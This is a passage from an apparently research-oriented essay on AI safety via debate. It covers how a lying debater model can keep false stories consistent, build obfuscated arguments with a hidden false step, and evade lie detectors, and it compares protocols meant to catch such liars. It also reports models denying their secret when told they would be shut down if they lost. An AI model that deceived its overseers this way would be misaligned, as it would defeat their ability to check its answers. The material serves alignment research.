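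Questioning copies of a model can also expose a lie when the model has written its secret down. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) told models to choose an object from a short list and record it in every reply. After a few questions, they split the conversation and asked each copy about a different one of the three to five objects still possible, so one copy should have said yes. When the instructions said that the model would be shut down if it lost, all the copies said no in 42% of games for Qwen-3-235B, 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and none for GPT-4o. None of the models did this when the instructions didn't mention losing or shutdown. Each "no" is believable in its own conversation because the object could still be one of the others, so the contradiction appears only when all the answers are compared.

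### Reasoning as if one fact were different

A liar does not have to choose between inventing everything in advance and making it all up as it goes along. It can fix one false fact and work out the consequences only when someone asks. For each question, it would have to

1. work out the true answer,
2. see whether that answer depends on the fact it has changed,
3. adjust the answer if it does, and
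4. check the result against what it has already said.

An honest debater can usually stop after the first step, so lying takes more effort. But the liar only has to do a little extra work on each question, not keep a whole false world consistent.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to do something very close to this in order to study how models behave when they believe something false. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt. They then gave it new false facts. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To test the model, they asked roughly how high above sea level Canada's capital is.

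In 9% of its replies to simple questions, the original model acted on the false fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general skill that it could apply to falsehoods it had never seen, so it did not need to learn a separate false world for each one.

This is good evidence that models can lie on demand, but it doesn't cover everything a debate would require. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The researchers also graded each answer separately, so a model could put Canada's capital at 3,000 meters in one answer and 5,000 in another and pass both times. And when a user insisted that the model was wrong, it backed down more often than a model trained on that one fact alone.

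### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of giving a model a false belief. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B and used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious nonsense. One was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

- *Prompting:* the instructions at the start of the conversation present the falsehood convincingly as true.
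- *Direct editing:* an algorithm changes the weights that link one idea to another, such as "the best temperature for baking cakes" to "450°F".
- *Training on documents:* the model trains on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and the like from a world in which the falsehood is true, mixed with ordinary web text.

They then asked questions that depended only indirectly on the falsehood. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models and document-trained models applied the false temperature in their answers, but directly edited models mostly did not. The edit often changed only one aspect of the fact or one of its consequences. Researchers call these consequences the edit's ripple effects. Making more edits for each fact did not reliably help.

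A further comparison shows that repeating a falsehood is much easier than working out its implications. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones.

The researchers also put the models under pressure by telling them to answer according to what they really believed, asking them to find mistakes in a text that assumed the falsehood, and having another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false belief, while document-trained models usually kept it and even tried to persuade the other model. However, beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

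These results do not measure how hard lying is. A document-trained model that treats its false belief as true is more like an honest debater who is wrong. The prompted model is closer to a liar, and it handled the linked facts well. It gave in under pressure, but it had no incentive to hold out, whereas debate training would reward a liar for doing so. One of the tests also included an explicit instruction to stop going along with the falsehood.

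### False worlds that already exist

A liar may not have to work out the consequences of its lie itself, because people have already done so for many false views. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post argues that most serious disagreements are between whole worldviews, which people have built to be "nearly self-consistent", so that other parts of the view explain away each apparent contradiction. For example, if someone objects that a God complex enough to create life would itself need a creator, a Christian can reply that God is perfectly simple and was never made. Whoever is right, the reply is part of an old and carefully developed system.

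A language model's training data includes a great deal of text written from inside such systems, as well as text that used to be true. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which therefore says that France, the 2018 winner, is the champion. That model is merely out of date, but a newer model could falsely claim that France was still champion by answering as if it were 2018, and its answers would be consistent with four years of sports reporting.

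This help has limits. Text that teaches a model a false view usually also contains the standard objections to it, so an opponent trained on the same text knows them too. And worldviews that have lasted for centuries have often survived because they contain few testable claims. They help a liar more in a debate about the origin of the universe than in one that requires predicting the date of the next eclipse.

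### Questions unrelated to the lie

A liar who keeps a story consistent can still be caught if lying shows in some other way. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed detecting lies by asking a model unrelated questions, without looking at its internals. The answers cannot contradict the lie, so any warning sign has to come from a change in how the model answers.

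The weakness of using unrelated questions to spot liars in debate is that training can remove a warning sign once it affects the reward. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately trained against one such sign. Their model sometimes mentioned the source of a false fact, with phrases like "the provided facts state", so in a second round of training they rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the source. It then mentioned the source less often, even on kinds of questions not used in that round. If a debate judge relied on unrelated questions, training would push liars to answer them as an honest debater would.

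### When the burden is heavy

The best predictor of how hard a lie will be to keep consistent is how badly it fits everything else the debater and the judge know. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well the implanted belief would hold up. For most of their tests, this probability alone accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts.

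How hard a lie is to defend in a debate also depends on whether the judge can check the facts it conflicts with. The false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law is hard to defend if the judge has an astronomy book. If the judge can't look anything up, the liar can give false figures for the lengths of the planets' years, and the honest debater can only contradict them. A lie about what someone said in an unrecorded meeting is easy to defend in either case, because it conflicts with almost nothing anyone could check.

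A short debate protects a liar mainly when the opponent doesn't know which questions would expose the lie. Ten questions picked at random may miss it, but an opponent who knows to ask about Mars needs only one.

People want to use debate for questions that judges cannot answer themselves, and on many of those questions judges can also check few of the facts linked to the answer. A liar therefore probably has the least to keep consistent where debate would be most useful, which weakens the hope that lying is too much work. The exception is when the debaters can trace their disagreement to something the judge can check.

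## False arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

A dishonest debater doesn't have to keep a false story consistent if it doesn't know where its own argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano kept encountering such arguments in 2020, after cross-examination had dealt with the ambiguity trick. Only a few of the many steps in these obfuscated arguments are false, so both debaters can know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which steps are false.

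If the honest debater asks ten saved copies of the liar about step 37, all ten answer that it is very probably true, because the liar believes it is. The same happens with every other step. The liar describes the world as accurately as it can and lies only about the conclusion, so its copies don't contradict each other.

### Building an argument with one false step

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a liar could build such an argument for any false claim F. The liar picks some claim A that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely. It then argues:

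1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In logic, an "if-then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two steps is wrong, but neither debater knows which. It is step 2 if A is true and step 1 if A is false.

The liar defends each step by the same method. For step 1 it picks another 50-50 claim, B, and for step 2 it picks C:

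- 1.1: If B is true, then A is true.
- 1.2: If 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- 2.1: If C is true, then step 2 is true.
- 2.2: If 2.1 is true, then step 2 is true.

Steps 1.1 and 1.2 together imply step 1, and steps 2.1 and 2.2 together imply step 2. Exactly one of the four is false:

| If A is | and | then the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |
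| false | B is true | 1.1 |
| false | B is false | 1.2 |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has probability 1/4, so each step is 75% likely to be true. Each further round doubles the number of steps, but still only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, and the liar can truthfully say that it is 99.9% sure of each.

An honest debater who could answer the right ten questions would find the false step, because each answer rules out half of the remaining steps. The liar therefore has to build its argument around questions that its opponent can't answer. This is easy in self-play, where the opponent is the same model and the liar can choose questions that it can't answer itself.

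A judge might well be suspicious of a statement like 1.2. In an ordinary debate, the liar looks for a relevant-sounding subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the false answer follows easily.

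Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying, including the iceberg problem. In the examples they published, the early branches don't show which half of the argument contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could do better.

### Hiding the factors of a large number

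*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) applies the same trick to RSA-2048, a number whose two prime factors nobody can find. The liar says that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims of each one that it contains no prime factor. At most two of these claims are false, because there are only two prime factors. A debater that could always tell which claim to challenge could use this ability to find the factors. Since nobody can find them, the honest debater has to guess, and it will almost certainly challenge a true claim.

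The honest debater can still cite the standard test for primes and say that one of the liar's intervals must contain a factor, even though it doesn't know which. But the liar can likewise reply that one of the steps in the proof behind the test must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. If so, the liar's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that the proof is right, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart in this way, and noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

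Barnes has also wondered how often a liar could do this. In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, she pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many steps, which is easy with factors but may often be hard. A reply suggested that weak versions are common. For example, a debater asked for the best bridge design can offer the best one it has found while suspecting that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with somewhat more computing time can show that a better design exists, whereas a little more time barely helps with factoring RSA-2048.

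### Sure of every step, but not of the conclusion

The liar's beliefs still look odd side by side, because it is confident in every step of the argument and doesn't believe the conclusion. Suppose that an argument has 100 steps, that all of them must hold, and that the liar is 99% sure of each. If the chances of error are independent, the probability that every step holds is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A debater who gives these numbers can't consistently say that the argument makes its conclusion 95% certain. To say that, the debater would have to be about 99.95% sure of each step.

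The liar can get around this with a very small lie, saying 99.95% when it believes 99%. To expose the lie, the judge would have to distinguish steps that fail once in 100 from steps that fail once in 2,000. A rule that scores debaters on their stated probabilities would penalize the lie very little on any one step.

The liar may not even have to exaggerate how likely each step is, because errors need not be independent. If exactly one of the 100 steps is false, each step can still be 99% likely to be true, but the conclusion cannot follow. If the steps are either all true or all false, the conclusion can be 99% likely too. So when each step is 99% likely, the chance that the conclusion follows can be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

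Debaters can describe such connections by giving conditional probabilities, which Barnes and Christiano added to their rules. An honest debater who knows that one of two claims is false, but not which, can say that the first is 50% likely and that the second has no chance of being true if the first is. This lets the honest debater state its view without contradicting itself, but gives the judge no reason to believe it.

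### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

A judge who distrusts long arguments could also reject honest ones, because an honest debater may need many steps to make its case. Experts often know an answer because they have concepts the judge lacks, or because they have seen many similar cases. Explaining the answer in terms the judge can follow may take a long argument, and an error in any step could invalidate it. A dishonest opponent can then claim that one of the steps must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which.

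Whether a complicated argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater say that it probably holds and the other say that it probably contains a mistake. Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because every step of the honest argument passes and so does almost every step of the obfuscated one. If one step in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random will miss it about 90% of the time.

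Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest arguments for comparison. Each contained about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. At the ends of the branches, where the judge would have to decide, the debaters disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with one close to 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a detail of physics. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

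A judge can't reliably identify an obfuscated argument by the fact that the liar didn't use it to reach its belief, because honest debaters also have to replace their intuitions with explicit steps that they never went through themselves. The honest debater could instead start a debate about whether the liar's argument is suspicious, but its best reason may be one the judge can't check, such as that it has solved many physics problems and this approach feels messy.

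Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are false. But if there is time to check nearly every step, the debaters can write out their arguments in full and have another model check them, without a complicated debate.

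The claim that lying takes more work than honesty therefore fails for long, fragile arguments. The liar may even have less to do than the honest debater, because it needs no real evidence for its steps. Later researchers have tried to change the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw.

### Asking questions with planted answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempt to counter such arguments, in which the honest debater tests whether the liar can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. In the RSA example, the honest debater multiplies two large primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the liar whether a certain interval contains a factor of the product. The honest debater already knows the answer. If the copy wrongly says no, its mistake shows that the liar makes such claims without being able to check them.

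This works only if the honest debater can make up questions with known answers, and if the copy can't tell them from real ones. For some problems the first condition fails. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a scrambled output that nobody knows how to trace back. If the debate is about which input produces one fixed output, the honest debater can't plant an answer, because it can't find such an input either. (If any output will do, the honest debater can choose an input first and ask about whatever output it gives.)

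A copy could also answer the planted question with "I don't know." That would count against the liar only if the planted question were about as hard as the real ones, a condition the researchers did not know how to state usefully.

### Betting against the opponent's probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob is wrong about and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the claim they have reached is true.

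Alice earns points when Bob's probability turns out to be wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. In the last round, Bob's probability has to match the judge's verdict. In earlier rounds, his probability for a claim is compared with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. If he is inconsistent in any round, Alice has a chance to earn points.

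The four-step argument for F shows why obfuscation stops helping a debater. Bob says that F has no chance of being true, that each step is 75% likely, and that exactly one of them is false. These statements are consistent with each other, so Alice can't earn a reward for finding a contradiction. She can only pick a step and bet against Bob's 75% estimate for it.

Suppose she says that 75% is too low for step 1.1. If the judge finds that the step is true, she gains 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If it is false, she loses 0.75. She doesn't know which step is false, so her expected gain is

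(3/4 × 0.25) − (1/4 × 0.75) = 0.

Betting the other way also gives zero. In ordinary debate, Bob would have had to find the false step, but here he only has to be as unsure as the evidence warrants. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. Alice would have done better to say honestly that F is false, because the rules also give her a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

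The protocol has two formal guarantees. The first is that Alice can secure a certain minimum reward by being honest, no matter what Bob does, if she knows the answer to the question and to every subclaim and her argument is stable in a sense explained below. The second is that if she often gives wrong answers, some Bob of limited size can push her average reward below that minimum, whether or not her argument is stable.

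The proof of the second guarantee shows that a good Bob exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find him. Bob starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them, and it shows that only a limited number of adjustments are necessary. But every adjustment uses the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find. Nobody can run this procedure, so training has to find Bob instead. When Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on this game in *When Debate Fails*, the models did not learn the honest equilibrium.

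Bob's size also grows exponentially with *q*, the number of subclaims in each round. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time.

### When small errors add up

Prover-estimator debate helps an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, no matter how the errors are related.

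Without stability, Bob can obfuscate as well. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with 100 necessary steps. Bob says that each step is 99% likely and that exactly one is false, so her conclusion must be false. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice gains very little by challenging any of them. Alice's argument has ρ = 100.

To make up for such errors, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in every round. Bob then loses as much on the subclaims as he could have gained by lying about the conclusion. But the stakes in the early rounds, including the reward for the answer itself, become tiny compared with those in the last round. If the stake in the last round is 1, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward after *d* further rounds is 1/ρ^(*d* + 1). With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, that is 1/256.

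The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the overall probability of an error in each subclaim, as in the definition above.

An honest debater can sometimes make an argument stable by adding evidence. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the method under the original definition, argues that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. In software, Alice could write many tests so that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. The judge still has to know whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that share a faulty dataset, for example, are not independent evidence.

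Barnes praised the mathematics in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, but said the result should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had described. She thought the problem had always been telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge can easily be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The stability condition comes close to doing this, because it rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not change people's views much.

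Buhl and colleagues make the best case for accepting the restriction, which is that when no stable argument exists, the protocol returns no answer instead of a false one. This makes the protocol safer, but it doesn't make honesty easier than lying on those questions, since the honest debater can't win there either.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the method assumes the two models are similar and that Bob can see Alice's reasoning or her information. If Alice is a much stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

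### A fixed chance of catching the lie

A newer protocol doesn't need Bob to know anything about where the flaw is. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random by a fixed rule, and the debate continues with that one. The judge decides the last subclaim.

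The main example is a debate about whether most of the research on some question supports a claim. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support the claim. If she is lying about the majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to read all 66, because if he picks one at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of picking one she is wrong about.

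The rule for other kinds of arguments generalizes this. Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, while ensuring that any set of subclaims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, because overturning the majority takes 17 reversals, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

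Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would overturn it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. If the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Li and colleagues also show that this sensitivity is the same as the stability condition of prover-estimator debate, so both protocols work for the same arguments.

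In a debate with *d* levels, Bob must pick a false subclaim at each level, so his chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions of the debate would catch a lie with 95% probability. That is much less work than checking the full argument, which contains 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the lowest level if each claim has 99 subclaims.

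The number of debates still grows quickly, to more than a million for ten levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgment is through questions and answers. When every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, getting the right result with probability 1 − *e* takes at least (1 − 2*e*)ρ^*d* questions. In the example with 64, 95% reliability takes at least 58 questions. That count includes any questions for which the honest debater predicts the human's answer on its own.

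### Dominant and Stackelberg equilibria

In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Alice wins every time if she gives a true answer, supports it with an argument that is not too sensitive, and answers every subclaim correctly, because Bob then can't object to her argument and any subclaim he picks is true. If she gives a false answer, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* if he follows the rule, no matter how she arranges the lie.

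If Bob happened to know where the lie was, he could go straight to it and would do better than the random rule in a single debate. But over enough repetitions, he would almost certainly find the lie by following the rule, so knowing where it is would help him very little.

Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, a weaker kind in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then plays the best reply to it. For every dishonest Alice, some Bob keeps her reward low, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. Suppose Alice usually puts her false steps near the beginning of an argument, and Bob learns to give those steps lower probabilities. If she starts putting them near the end, she can exploit his old probabilities and be rewarded for lying until he adjusts.

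A dominant strategy should be easier to learn because the best behavior stays the same as the opponent changes, so training can keep reinforcing the same behavior. With a Stackelberg equilibrium, training moves Alice toward the right behavior only if Bob has already learned to answer her current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In the newer protocol, Bob's rule depends only on the structure of Alice's argument, so he doesn't need to learn her habits.

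The new guarantee also holds for each question separately. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over a set of questions, so Alice can be wrong on a small fraction of them even at equilibrium.

Li and colleagues didn't train any models, so their claim that learning will be more stable is a prediction. The training signal favoring honesty may also be weak. In the three-level example, a lying Alice can still win as many as 63 of 64 debates, while an honest one wins all 64. Training would have to detect that difference among everything else that affects the reward. Honesty does better because the lie has a fixed chance of coming to light, however little effort it took, not because the protocol makes lying more work.

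### Arguments the new protocol rules out

Suppose Alice correctly says that 50 of the 99 papers support her claim. A single false answer would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The argument has a sensitivity of 50, so under a limit of 4 she loses even though everything she said was correct.

An argument that depends on all *n* of its steps being true has a sensitivity of *n*. Most mathematical proofs are arguments of this kind, as is the argument that a program has no security flaws because none of its parts has any.

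Alice can't avoid the problem by repeatedly splitting a 1,024-step proof in half. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, so it passes Bob's check. But it takes ten splits to get down to a single step, so if one step is false, Bob's chance of reaching it is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, the same as if he picked a step at random. The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano built from formal logic are therefore as hard to expose as before.

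Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural, because people should be suspicious of an argument that relies on many uncertain judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong. This reasoning is persuasive for reviews of scientific evidence, but less so where the steps are precise and the conclusion really depends on all of them. Another approach may work for mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate for the rest.

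That leaves long arguments that need every step and that no computer can check. Barnes still hopes for a protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Such a protocol would let an honest debater win with a long proof but prevent a liar from winning with a list of intervals that supposedly contain no factors. The lower bound limits how it could work. Li and colleagues suggest that it might exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or use human judgment in some way other than asking for verdicts, but they don't know how to do either.

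## Why an honest but uncertain debater can contradict itself

If an honest debater is unsure of an answer, its saved copies may disagree with each other, and in cross-examination, disagreement counts as a sign of lying. A liar using an obfuscated argument can avoid this problem because it believes almost every step, so its copies can agree.

This is a real danger under the 2019 rules, because the questioner chooses which of the copies' answers to quote to the judge, and the judge assumes that one side never lies. Barnes and colleagues preferred this assumption to having the judge weigh two whole arguments, which can be much harder than spotting a lie. But a judge looking for a lie may mistake an honest debater's doubt for one.

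### Ten answers to one question

Suppose Alice, who is honest, thinks it 60% likely that a new drug damages the liver. Bob asks ten of her copies whether it does, and accepts only "yes" or "no". If the copies answer independently and in proportion to Alice's belief, each says yes with probability 0.6. For a belief of *p*, the probability that the ten answers include at least one contradiction is

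1 − *p*¹⁰ − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

| Alice's belief | Chance of a contradiction in ten answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 89.3% |
| 95% | 40.1% |
| 99% | 9.6% |

A liar with a fixed story gives the same answer all ten times, so a contradiction would be evidence that the debater is honest rather than this kind of liar. Suppose the judge thinks the copies are equally likely to belong to such a liar or to an honest debater who is 95% sure. The honest debater's ten answers all match with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.599. If all ten answers match, the judge should raise the probability of a liar from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.599), or about 63%.

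Alice could avoid contradictions by always giving the answer she thinks more likely. All ten copies would then say yes. But they would also say yes if she were 99.9% sure, so the judge would learn nothing about her doubt.

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same question when they are guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. The model stated these guesses too confidently to count as honest, but it was not defending a false story, so a judge would be wrong to take the contradictions as proof of a deliberate lie.

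Bob can also look for questions that are likely to produce disagreement. In one version of the game, a debater loses outright if a teammate answers the same question differently. A reader of the writeup by Barnes and colleagues commented that the opponent could then ask something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest players would probably disagree, like a harder version of the question about a tree falling in an empty forest. Another comment pointed out that one player might say "dog" and the other "canine", so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

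Showing the judge all ten answers would help, because the judge could estimate from six yeses and four noes that Alice thinks "yes" is about 60% likely, but letting Alice say "60%" is simpler.

### Scoring a stated probability

Barnes and Christiano's later rules let debaters state probabilities, so all of Alice's copies can give the same figure. But the judge can no longer simply award the win to whoever gave the better answer, because that rewards exaggeration.

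One example is a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. The liar's figure is closer whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the liar wins 98% of the time. A debater trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which stating one's real probability maximizes the expected score. One such rule gives each debater the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what turned out to be the case. The expected scores are then

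- honest debater: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098
- liar: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184

Scores closer to zero are better, so the honest debater does better on average. The same holds for any claim. If the real probability is *q* and a debater states *p*, its expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope of this score with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*.

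To keep the game zero-sum, each debater's reward can be its own score minus its opponent's. The liar then gains about 0.02 whenever the claim is true and loses about 5.3 whenever it is false. This makes honesty the better policy, but the large losses that discourage lying are rare. In 50 such debates, there is a 36% chance that every claim is true and the liar finishes ahead. And if developers capped the loss in a single debate below about 0.98, perhaps to keep training stable, exaggerating would again be the better policy.

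Smaller exaggerations carry an even smaller penalty. A liar might say 99.95% instead of 99% at each step of a long argument, which under the logarithmic rule raises the average penalty by about 0.02 per step.

Applying a scoring rule also requires knowing whether the claim was true, and in a debate the only answer available is the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge gets one claim in ten wrong, whether the claim is true or false. A claim that is 98% likely to be true then has an 88.4% chance of a "true" verdict (0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1). The debater therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 88.4% instead of the 98% it believes.

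### Answers that depend on each other

Honest probabilities for separate claims can mislead a judge who combines them. Suppose the liar's argument needs two claims, A and B, and Alice knows that exactly one of them is false but not which. If she is asked about each separately, she says 50%. A judge who multiplies these answers will think there is a 25% chance that both claims are true, but Alice knows they can't both be true.

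Barnes and Christiano added a rule for such cases, called conditioning, which prevents this mistake. Both sides answer each of a debater's questions on the assumption that the same debater's earlier answers were right, so the product is zero, as it should be.

Conditioning works less well in cross-examination, because the copy of Alice that answers has to know what to assume. Bob can ask one copy about A and another about B, then quote both answers of 50% together. Both answers are correct, but the judge can't tell from them that A and B can't both be true. Alice can explain this if she has room, but the explanation becomes hard with many linked claims. Fully describing how 20 yes-or-no claims depend on each other takes 2²⁰ − 1 probabilities, or about a million. The conditioning rule normally avoids this by requiring only the probabilities that come up along the path the debate takes, but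 in cross-examination Bob can ask about claims outside that path.

An honest debater can also contradict itself when it relies on rough estimates. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which the debaters know the total for a long range of numbers but can only estimate the count in each half. If the total is 1,000 and the estimates are 480 and 530 (made-up figures), an honest debater who reports them contradicts the total, because they add up to 1,010. A liar who claims a total of 1,020 can add 5 to each estimate, giving 485 and 535, which match the false total. The honest debater could also make its estimates fit by subtracting 5 from each, but the copy that answers about one half would have to consider the other half too, even though nobody has asked about it.

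### How coherent models are

Probabilities are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. If someone gives an event a probability of 50% and its opposite 60%, those probabilities are incoherent whether or not the event happens.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of this kind, using questions about future events. They asked each question separately and counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the tests that paired a question with its negation and 56% of those that reworded the question. So an honest debater built on that model would often have contradicted itself without changing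 its mind.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but the problem remains. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges, using 14 questions, each in a separate session.

To measure incoherence, they treated each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. If the prices are incoherent, a gambler can make money whatever the stock does by combining bets into what is called a Dutch book. In one example, a model gave 40% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to one or the other happening. A gambler who buys the first two bets and sells the combined bet, with a third of a unit on each, makes a certain profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or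 about 0.011. The three probabilities would each have to move by the same amount, about 1.1 percentage points, to become coherent.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So on this test the newer and generally stronger models were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. The test covered only stock returns, a narrow subject, so it doesn't show that these models are less coherent about everything.

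Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questioning, using only GPT-OSS-120B. Several of their results bear on cross-examination:

- When they asked each question five times, 95% of the answers were identical in all five. Repeating a question would therefore reveal few contradictions in this model's stated probabilities.
- Questions that linked two stocks or several days increased the incoherence.
- When they asked all 14 questions in one session, the incoherence fell almost to what rounding would produce.
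- Irrelevant remarks increased it, in some cases about tenfold. The worst was a note from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" had an effect.

Keeping the copies apart is meant to expose liars, but these results suggest that it makes an honest debater less coherent too. The opponent also writes the questions, and could put a distracting remark in one but not the next.

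A possible compromise is to ask a single saved copy all the linked questions at once. The copy still doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it has to commit to its answers, but it can check that they fit together. A liar could also do this to produce a coherent false story. The opponent would then have to find the false part of the story instead of catching the liar in a contradiction. This is possible in the iceberg debate, but not when the liar has obfuscated its argument.

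The judge could also tolerate small discrepancies. This seems fine for a model like GPT-OSS-120B, which needed to change its answers by only about 0.2 percentage points on average. It is riskier in long arguments, where the debaters may disagree by only a few points at the end of each branch. If the judge ignores gaps of that size, the liar can exploit them.

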